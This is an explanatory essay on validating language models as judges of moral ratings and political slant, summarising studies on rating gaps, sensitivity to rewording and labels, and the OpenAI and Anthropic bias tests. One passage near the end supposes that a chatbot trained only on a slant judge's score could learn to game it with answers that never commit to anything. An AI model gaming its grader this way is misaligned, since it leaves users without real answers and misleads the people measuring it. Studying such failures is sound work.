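| Reads a friend's diary | −2 | −4 |

The correlation is 1, yet the model's ratings differ from people's by 1.2 points on average. This difference doesn't affect how the acts are ranked, but it matters for a system that flags every act rated below −3. Such a system would flag reading the diary if it used the model's ratings, but would flag none of the acts if it used people's ratings.

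Lin's concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, lowers the score for such differences:

concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of people's ratings + variance of model's ratings + squared difference in means)

In the example the covariance is 4, the variances are 2 and 8, and the means are equal, so the concordance is 8/10, or 0.8.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found a similar problem in real ratings, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). They compared the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with ratings by GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did,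 and bad acts lower.

One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other model used 16, whereas the average human ratings had 57 different values. Averaging explains part of this difference, because an average over many people can fall on any decimal. It also pulls human scores towards the middle, since an average reaches the end of the scale only if everybody chooses it. Still, the models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently, which would be a serious weakness in a model judge comparing two decent pieces of advice.

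The count of 52 also needs a baseline, because with enough raters even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide one in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They had 727 Americans rate 144 scenarios from −4 to +4, then repeatedly split the ratings in half and compared the halves. These differed by an average of 0.23 points per scenario, and the difference was statistically significant every time, so even two groups of people fail a strict test of zero difference.

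The models' errors were larger than that. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a correlation of 0.97 with the human averages and a mean squared error of 1.00, or a typical error of about one point. Qwen-3-32B, a smaller open model, had a correlation no higher than GPT-5's but a mean squared error of only 0.57, or a typical error of about 0.75 points. A researcher who chose a judge by correlation alone could therefore pick the model whose scores were further from the human averages.

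Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-5's ratings were not significantly higher or lower than people's on average. This is some evidence against a constant bias, but comparing averages wouldn't detect stretching, because the doubled ratings in the invented example have the same average as the originals.

### Matching a range of opinions

A model's ratings can vary much less across runs than ratings vary across people, so ten runs of the same question are not equivalent to ten raters. When Schröder and colleagues asked people to rate somebody who pays off debts before buying food for their children, the standard deviation of the ratings was 2.34 points. Across ten runs of GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, it was 0.06 points.

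Dillion and colleagues asked models directly for the spread of opinion, either as the share of people who would choose each option or as the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. For most models, both methods came closer to the real distributions than asking the same question 500 times. The best method varied by model, and Qwen-3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

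Another common method is to describe a person and have the model answer as that person. Dillion and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, on family-values questions from a survey in 32 countries. They gave the model each respondent's sex, age, country, education, work, religion and place of residence. Its answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the real respondents. Some mismatch is inevitable because people with the same background disagree. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of using prompts to simulate a panel of liberals and conservatives, though the study didn't test political identity.

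GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed, but its confidence had almost no relation to the size of its error (a correlation of −0.02), so it is little help in identifying which ratings are inaccurate.

### One changed word

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models did well on the 2023 scenarios because the wording was familiar. They changed the meaning of 30 scenarios by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. They then randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 to +4.

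| Change to the scenario | People: before, after | GPT-4o-mini: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Pays debts before buying things for themselves / food for their children | 2.56, −0.32 | 3.70, 3.81 |
| Campaigns to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60, −1.35 | 3.86, 3.81 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him / shave him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Sets traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78, 1.24 | −3.96, −1.59 |

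GPT-4o-mini rated paying debts before feeding one's children as highly ethical, while people's ratings were divided and slightly negative on average. Across all 30 pairs of original and reworded versions, rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between ratings of the two versions was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini.

The other models' ratings also shifted less than people's did. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings shifted by 1.18 points. Those of Centaur, a version of the same model that its developers had trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, shifted by 1.25, so the extra training did little to correct this weakness. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to sentences with similar words, not to situations with similar meanings. The traps are a partial exception, since GPT-4o-mini's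 rating moved by more than two points when rats replaced the cats, though not far enough to match people's ratings.

Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the reworded sentences made little sense, such as ones in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten or closes the lift door on an elderly mosquito. Their participants rated the reworded items as more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. When Dillion and colleagues accounted for both differences, the models' extra error on the reworded items fell from 1.08 points to 0.44 and was no longer significant.

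This reply weakens the original result but doesn't overturn it. With 30 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining error runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so confusion might explain all of the extra error or none of it. The sentence about debts and food, however, is clear. Adjusting for human disagreement may also remove some of the error that matters, since Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that models may do worse on contested questions. Those are the questions on which people most want moral advice.

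Dillion and colleagues' own rewordings gave stronger evidence in the models' favour. They rewrote 72 scenarios into coherent new ones that differed in the harm or help done, the victim's vulnerability or the person's intention. Ratings from four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, correlated with people's ratings at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new scenarios, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. The average error rose by only 0.08 points, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20. Models can evidently rate many new situations about as well as familiar ones. A model used as a judge should also have to pass a different test, in which one decisive word is changed in an otherwise familiar sentence.

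### Option labels

When a language model compares two texts, the labels used for them can determine its answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses who will die. They gave 50,000 such dilemmas to Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and the moral preferences they calculated from its choices almost entirely reversed. Swapping "Case 1" and "Case 2" also changed those preferences substantially.

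The earlier study's second flaw was that some kinds of victim appeared more often under one label than the other. Suppose the option that saves people instead of pets is "Case 1" in 60 per cent of the questions. A model that always answers "Case 1" would seem to prefer people to pets by 60 to 40, even though the victims had no effect on its answers. When Oh and Demberg balanced the labels, several apparent preferences disappeared in some models.

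On questions without a real dilemma, the models' accuracy stayed high however the researchers worded the prompt. Labels probably matter most when the two options are close, as they are in many comparisons between a model's advice and a person's. Dillion and colleagues note that newer and larger models are generally less sensitive to formatting, but researchers can easily check this by running every comparison in both orders.

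### Who is asking, and whose party wrote it

Information about the user can also change a rating. For *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) tested two small 2025 models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in July 2026. A simulated user first named one of 20 professions, such as judge, social worker or debt collector, and discussed ordinary work over four messages without taking a moral position. The user then asked how wrong one of ten acts was, from 0 to 100. The researchers ran each combination of profession and act 30 times per model, for a total of 12,000 conversations.

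GPT-4.1-mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36.2 points across users' professions, and its rating for depriving somebody of pleasure varied by 36.8. For some professions, it rated breaking the law as worse than killing. Gemini's widest range was 21.7 points, for breaking the law. The shifts often fitted the user's job. Users whose jobs involved enforcing rules, such as repossession agents, tended to get harsher ratings for lawbreaking than community organisers did.

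The researchers also calculated eta squared, the share of the variation in an act's ratings that lies between professions:

| Act | GPT-4.1-mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving | 73 | 61 |
| Breaking the law | 62 | 31 |
| Cheating | 44 | 44 |
| Killing | 37 | 11 |
| Restricting freedom | 21 | 17 |

By convention, an effect that explains more than 14 per cent of the variance is large, but the shift in ratings can still be tiny if the ratings barely vary. Gemini's ratings for killing averaged 99.5 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so its 11 per cent is a share of very little variation. The ranges in points better indicate whether a user would notice the shift.

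The study had no neutral condition, because in pilot tests the models inferred a profession even from a generic conversation. The results therefore show that ratings depend on who is asking, but they don't show which profession's ratings are distorted. The study also didn't vary political identity. A researcher who uses a model as a judge should still start a new conversation for every text and leave out anything about the user.

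Party names have a similar effect. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) had four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, label 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, neutral or negative. Each statement appeared without a party name and with each of four names. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might be attributed to the Greens in one version and to the far-right Freedom Party in another. The Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17.2 points.

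Ten human coders had shown the same kind of bias in an earlier experiment, but only for those two parties, while the models also reacted to the centre-left and centre-right parties. When researchers analysed both groups with the same statistical method, the Greens' name raised "positive" labels by about 46 points for the models and 22 for people. Using the name isn't always a mistake, since the same vague sentence can mean different things from different parties, but it is a mistake when a rating is supposed to reflect the text alone. Automated graders of political slant face the same risk.

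### Errors that cancel out

People sometimes give survey answers that make them look good instead of honest ones, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Kotte (2026, *Two Wrongs, No Right*) looked for a similar bias in three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. When labelling tweets, Zephyr missed 73 per cent of the offensive ones, which resembles a reluctance to apply the label. Mistral made the opposite error on hate speech, flagging 60 per cent of the harmless tweets as hateful.

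On abortion, all three models leaned towards neutral labels. Human annotators had labelled 67.5 per cent of the tweets as against abortion, while Zephyr labelled 27.9 per cent that way and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9 per cent. A study that used the models' labels would greatly understate the opposition. Instructing Mistral to pay attention to safety and fairness lowered its figure to 37.1 per cent. Social desirability is one possible explanation, but small models may also miss a stance that a short tweet only implies.

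A correct total is poor evidence that a model labels individual texts accurately. Zephyr labelled 43.0 per cent of 500 tweets as hate speech, the same share as the human labels, but it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285. If the missed tweets came mostly from one political side and the false alarms from the other, the total would still be right, but a comparison between the sides would be badly wrong.

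### Good deeds and good grammar

A judge also has to separate moral goodness from other kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about very good or very bad acts, such as donating a kidney or selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. People kept morality and grammar apart, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their two ratings. Most of the open models mixed them, and four had correlations of 0.33 to 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to +10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water.

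The closed models' ratings of grammar did not vary with the morality of the scene, but some of the models' ratings of economic value did. The researchers added an object, such as a watch, to each scene and asked the models to rate the object's economic value. In GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, these ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the morality of the scene, although the scene's morality was irrelevant to the object's price.

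Cho and colleagues found that moral content influenced model judges' grammar ratings more than grammar influenced their moral ratings. Moral ratings from Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of 0.97 with people's moral ratings and only 0.05 with grammar. However, the acts being rated ranged from heroic to monstrous, so a half-point effect from polish would hardly show, even though it could exceed the moral difference between two pieces of advice about a birthday party.

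The mixing matters most when a researcher uses a model to measure fluency. To find out whether GPT-4's lead over the students came from style, a researcher might have a model score each text's fluency and then compare texts with equal scores. If the model gives higher fluency scores to texts with kinder advice, this matching would remove part of the real moral difference and make style seem more important than it was. A simple check is to give the model the same advice with and without mistakes and see whether either score changes when it shouldn't.

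### Finding moral content

Models do much better at detecting moral content in a text. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. Nearly 700 people had already given these texts over 250,000 labels. The models had to identify which of Haidt's five moral foundations, such as fairness or loyalty, each text expressed.

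The researchers did not treat the majority label as the truth. Their Bayesian model estimates how often each annotator detects a foundation that is present and how often they report one that is absent, then uses these rates to weigh the labels:

probability that it is present ∝ how common it is × how likely each annotator's label would be if it were present

Suppose 20 per cent of texts express loyalty, and two annotators each detect half of those texts and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. If one says yes to a text and the other says no, a majority vote would have to break the tie at random. The error rates give a better estimate. The weight for "present" is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05, and the weight for "absent" is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.072. The probability that the text expresses loyalty is therefore 0.05/0.122, about 41 per cent.

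| Average error | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed moral content that was present | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| Reported moral content that was absent | 16.1 | 10.1 |

The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They raised more false alarms than people did, but the additional texts they found seem to justify this. If one text in ten expressed a foundation, a model would find 81 of every 100 such texts and a person 47, and about a third of the flags would be correct in both cases. However, DeepSeek-V3 ranked below the middle for fairness on the Reddit comments, and GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested only on the news passages, was close to the middle for three of the five foundations.

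The method may make the models look more accurate than they are, however. The researchers added each model to the pool as one more annotator, so its labels helped determine the estimated truth. The news passages had only about 1.3 human labels each, which gave the model's label considerable weight. The method also assumes that each text has one correct answer, so if liberals and conservatives see different moral content in the same sentence, it counts some of their disagreement as error. In a separate check, an expert reviewed a selection of texts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the model in most cases.

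Noticing a moral issue is a different skill from judging it. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, an account of the same study, cautions that sensitivity to moral signals does not mean a model has values. People could sensibly use a model to pick out the texts that need a moral rating, then rate those texts themselves.

### The same verdict with kinder motives

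Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at judgments of why a person acted, which readers also consider when deciding whether a writer is virtuous. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing for treatment that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the doctor's character and motives from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of two samples of 125 and 742 people.

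The models' character ratings correlated with people's across the four versions, at 0.90 to 0.95 for the smaller sample. Each correlation uses only four points, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost equally.

People and models differed much more in how they rated the doctor's motives. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as caring about others no more than one who stayed silent (−0.01 points), but every model rated the reporting doctor higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the reporting doctor as wanting more to harm the colleague (+0.66), while the models' ratings of this changed little or inconsistently. Rescaling the models' scores would not remove these differences, because the models linked the same act to different motives than people did.

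*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, November 2026) found the same charitable pattern in four newer models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). Compared with people, all four rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more concerned for others, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and less intent on harm, by 0.08 to 1.71 points.

Wu and Shi looked for the source of the pattern in Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model whose internal activity they could measure. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that read one property from that activity, on short texts that state a person's motive. They then put the probe reading and the model's rating on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. When the doctor reported to the hospital, both the probe reading (0.10) and the rating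 (−0.02) for the wish to harm were low, so there was no sign that the model had detected malice and left it out of its rating. For duty, the probe reading was 0.69 but the rating was 1.18, so the model rated the doctor as more dutiful than its internal activity indicated.

The model could recognise malice when the story gave a reason for it. For a similar story about an insurance employee, people explained the whistleblower's behaviour in their own words, and 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of their answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues. At most 1 per cent of Gemma's answers mentioned such a wish, but the share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent when the researchers added a sentence about a grudge.

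Both studies rely on stories about whistleblowers, so the pattern may not extend to other acts. People's suspicions may also be wrong, but a model that replaces human raters has to reproduce them, and the newest models tested here did not. As with severity, a model's charity would largely cancel out in a comparison if it applied equally to every writer, but it would skew the comparison if it applied only to a writer whose motives people found suspicious.

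### How to validate a model judge

Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human responses for every new application. They also cite an objection that if researchers have to collect human data anyway, they may as well use those data and skip the model. This is persuasive for a study with 50 texts. For one with 5,000, a few hundred human-rated texts can show whether the model's other ratings are usable, provided that they are a random sample of the same material. The checks should cover the failures described above:

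1. State whose ratings the model is to replace. Collect ratings from that group, with enough liberals and conservatives to report each side separately.
2. Report the average gap, the typical error and the concordance as well as the correlation, for each side and for human and model texts separately. Compare the errors with the difference between two halves of the human panel, and set the largest acceptable error beforehand.
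3. Reword some of the texts. Include paraphrases that should leave the rating alone and small changes that should alter it, and have people rate both.
4. Run every pairwise comparison in both orders and with different labels, and report how often the verdict changes.
5. Remove party names, authors and details about the user, then put them back in a sample to measure their effect. Do the same with spelling and grammar.
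6. For yes-or-no labels, count misses and false alarms separately on each political side.
7. Repeat the checks when the model's version, the instructions, the reasoning setting or the subject changes.

A judge with a steady error can still be useful, because researchers can use the human-rated sample to correct its average. Suppose a model gives 5,000 replies an average fairness score of 5.6 out of 7. On a random 300 of them, the model's scores average 5.5 and people's average 4.9. Subtracting the difference of 0.6 gives a corrected average of 5.0 for the full set. If liberals average 5.3 on the sample and conservatives 4.5, their corrected averages are 5.4 and 4.6.

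## Scoring the political slant of chatbot answers

Researchers and companies that score the political slant of chatbots must also choose between human and model raters. They can show the answers to a panel of users and average the slant they perceive, or write a rubric that defines slant and have human coders or a model apply it. The two methods can give very different results. In 2025 a panel of Americans rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning of the major chatbots. Later that year, a Claude model applying Anthropic's rubric scored Grok 4 at 96 per cent for even-handedness, slightly above its scores for Claude models.

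### What ten thousand Americans saw

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the panel study in 2025. They asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 topics, including school vouchers, tariffs and birthright citizenship. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans compared the anonymous answers head to head and gave 180,126 judgements, or 18 each.

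Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants compared two answers, said whether one was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then gave the direction of any bias. A model's slant score is an average of these judgements, and a negative score means a lean towards the Democrats.

| Model | Average slant | Topics leaning Democratic | Topics leaning Republican | Topics with no slant |
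|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 3 | 21 |

If a judgement of Democratic slant counts as −1, Republican slant as +1 and no slant as 0, o3's average is −0.17, meaning that judgements of Democratic slant outnumbered those of Republican slant by 17 per hundred. Each model received about 250 judgements on each topic. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the margin of error for a topic's average is roughly 0.09, so a topic with a slight slant could easily end up in the last column. The panel therefore saw no clear slant on Gemini's 21 topics, but this doesn't prove that Gemini was neutral on them.

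*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that models were asked, among other questions, whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition on the grounds that it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer left out victims' families and any deterrent effect, and participants saw it as left-leaning.

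On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven of the eight. Participants saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. The average slant ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ significantly from neutral.

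The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Participants rated them as less slanted and of higher quality, and said they would be more likely to use a model that wrote this way. The Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived left slant fell especially sharply among Republicans. A slant score therefore describes a model together with its instructions. The neutral answers had both more balanced arguments and more cautious wording, so it is less clear how much each affected the ratings. Adding the cautious words to the original arguments would show how much the wording contributes.

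In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second run with the major models released by late summer 2025. All of them except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok leaned furthest left. Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models. Each party's supporters rated answers that leaned their way higher in quality than other people did, but all three groups gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant.

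Hall concludes that Americans generally prefer neutral political answers to ones that echo their views. But readers may call an answer slanted because they dislike it, so the link between perceived slant and quality has the same weakness as the guess gap in studies of authorship. The neutrality instruction is better evidence because the researchers chose which answers it applied to. However, the questions contained no opinion for the model to agree with, so users who have just stated their own view may still prefer a chatbot that takes their side, as people did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts.

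### The text, the reader and the parties

Republicans see more left slant in chatbot answers than Democrats do, so a panel with more Republicans would rate the same answers as further left. Scores from different panels are comparable only if the researchers report each party separately or weight the parties equally.

But readers' politics cannot fully explain the result. Democrats mostly saw a left slant too, though a weaker one. They would have seen a right slant if the scores reflected only the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people on both sides to see the same report as biased against them. Something in the answers must therefore have produced the left slant. The answers were also anonymous, which kept opinions about Musk or OpenAI from affecting the scores.

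Perceived slant also depends on what the parties stand for at the time. An answer warning that tariffs raise prices would have sounded fairly Republican in 2005. By 2025, after the party had embraced Donald Trump's tariffs, the same answer sounded like criticism of the party. A chatbot can therefore appear to move left even if its answers stay the same. Researchers could measure this effect by showing every new panel a few dozen answers from earlier years. If the ratings of those answers shift, the readers or the parties have changed, and researchers can subtract that shift from any change in the chatbots' scores.

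Perceived slant is the right measure for some purposes. For example, a company that wants both Republicans and Democrats to trust its chatbot needs to know whether they see its answers as slanted. But perceived slant can't show whether an answer is accurate, and Hall acknowledges that readers may see a factually correct answer as slanted.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

A rubric uses a written definition of slant instead of readers' impressions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal version complains of racist militarisation at the border, and the charged conservative version says the country is being invaded.

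GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, acts as the judge. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes;
- repeating and amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully where there are several legitimate views;
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason.

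The judge combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models scored as high as 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote scored above zero. Charged prompts produced the most bias, and charged liberal prompts produced more than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI's scores don't show whether a slant is liberal or conservative. A chatbot that amplified liberal anger for liberals and conservative anger for conservatives would do badly on OpenAI's test, but a panel that read both sets of answers might see no slant on average. So OpenAI's 0.138 for o3 and the panel's −0.17 measure different things, although o3 did poorly on both.

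OpenAI also applied the rubric to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the fact that most people use ChatGPT for something other than politics. The share of biased answers among political responses would be far more informative. If one response in a hundred is about politics, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones, and if one in a thousand is, it would be 10 per cent.

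OpenAI checked the judge against its reference answers, which illustrate the standards in its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Such a check can show that the judge applies OpenAI's idea of objectivity correctly, but not that liberals and conservatives share that idea.

### Anthropic's mirrored requests

Anthropic published its test a month later, while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it calls "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence.

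Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read both answers and judged whether they were equally helpful, deep and well supported. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent on this measure of even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66. The judge also recorded how often a model acknowledged opposing views (46 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 31 per cent for Llama 4) and how often it refused to answer (5 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 9 per cent for Llama 4).

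The comparison between companies is not quite fair, because Claude was tested with its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic had recently added instructions to be even-handed to Claude's prompt. It acknowledges that such instructions can change the results appreciably, and the results of the neutrality instruction in the panel study also suggest this. Part of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from the instructions.

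Anthropic checked its judge, Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. Most pairs are graded even-handed, so much of this agreement would occur by chance. If about 90 per cent of the checked pairs were graded even-handed, which is the average across the six models, the agreement with GPT-5 is about 0.57 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. This check also would not reveal a slant that the grading models share.

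Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Claude's stricter reading seems closer to the purpose of the test, since a polite non-answer to one side is still unequal treatment. But the disagreement shows that two judges with the same rubric can apply different definitions of even-handedness.

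Mirrored requests also miss some kinds of slant. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still recommend abolition when a user asks what the country should do. This may be why Grok did well with Anthropic's judge and badly with the American panel, which read answers to direct questions. The two tests may also have used different versions of Grok or different settings.

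In October 2026 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99 per cent for its newer Claude models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site also tested Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 36 mirrored pairs of its own, using a judge from another company, which passed 34 to 36 of the pairs. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true rate of about 82 to 98 per cent, and a result of 36 with any rate above about 90. The test therefore supports the claim that these models are usually even-handed on such requests, but it is too small to confirm the 99 per cent figure. Scores this close to 100 also make it hard to distinguish between models.

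### Should companies mark their own work?

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall raises three objections to the companies' tests. A model may fail to detect a slant that it shares, much as partisans seldom think they are biased. Models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. And even if the ratings were accurate, the public would have little reason to trust companies that grade their own products. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which also makes language models, though his proposals would apply to Meta as well.

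The second objection is empirical, and his panel study supports it. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutral answers on request but could not assess bias the way the respondents did. This result dates from spring 2025, and newer models may do better. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A judge that made this error would find a left slant in a neutral chatbot. The models also correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. The models that Ceron and colleagues used to classify training data made a different error, missing many left-leaning articles, so the direction of a new judge's errors cannot be assumed.

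Automated grading is cheap and repeatable. A company can rerun thousands of prompts each time it changes a model, and outsiders can do the same with Anthropic's test because its prompts and grading instructions are public. Hall acknowledges that surveys as large as his are too expensive to run regularly. He suggests occasionally surveying small groups of users and training models to predict their ratings, though he said in May 2025 that models could not yet do this accurately.

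Model judges are more reliable when the question is narrow. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 recorded which known arguments on a topic appeared in an answer, which passage dealt with each, and what role that passage played, rather than rating slant itself. The researchers then calculated the political tilt from how many of each side's arguments the answering model covered, which it put first, and how much it elaborated on them. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with two human annotators on whether an argument appeared was 0.90 and 0.89, slightly higher than the 0.85 between the annotators. Someone still has to decide which arguments belong on the list and which side each one favours, but readers can inspect and dispute a list more easily than a model's overall rating.

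A biased judge can also be good enough for measuring change. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses three models from different companies to score each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), then subtracts the score of a baseline answer from the score of an answer given under another condition, such as after the user has stated an opinion. If the judges place every answer two points too far left, subtraction removes this error, just as it removes a rater's severity. Some error remains if it is larger in some conditions than in others, for example because the judges detect left-wing wording less readily than right-wing wording.

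If developers train a chatbot only on a judge's score for political slant, it could learn to score as neutral by giving answers that never commit to anything. The judge in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) therefore gives two scores. One places the answer between a left-wing and a right-wing example, and the other measures whether the answer addresses the question and reaches a real conclusion.

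None of this addresses Hall's point about trust. A company could address it by letting an outside body choose the prompts and the judge, and by having a panel of people from both parties rate a random sample of the same answers.

### Thirty words or no limit

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* sorted several chatbots' answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43 per cent and presented both sides in the other 57 per cent, as The Decoder reports. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

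Grok 4.3 had the widest spread. According to Business Today (2026), 40 per cent of its answers had only left-leaning arguments, 33 per cent had only right-leaning ones and 27 per cent had both. Grok was more balanced than Claude across all its answers, with left-only answers outnumbering right-only ones by 7 percentage points, compared with 43 for Claude. But Grok's individual answers were more often one-sided, at 73 per cent compared with 43 per cent for Claude.

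The *Post* had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. A critic suspected that these instructions had caused much of the slant, and repeated the test while removing them in stages. In the last stage, the critic left out both the instructions and some of the questions.

| Version of the test | What changed | GPT-5.5, left-only (%) | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only (%) |
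|---|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s result | – | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| No word limit | Instructions | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| No instructions at all | Instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| No fringe questions either | Questions | 15.8 | 0 |

The critic got a similar result for GPT-5.5 and 38.0 per cent for Claude when using the *Post*'s instructions, so rerunning the test explains little of the fall. Removing the instructions lowered GPT-5.5's figure by 46 points on the same questions, so the original figure depended heavily on a format few users ask for. Even an instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side, though that effect was within the margin of error.

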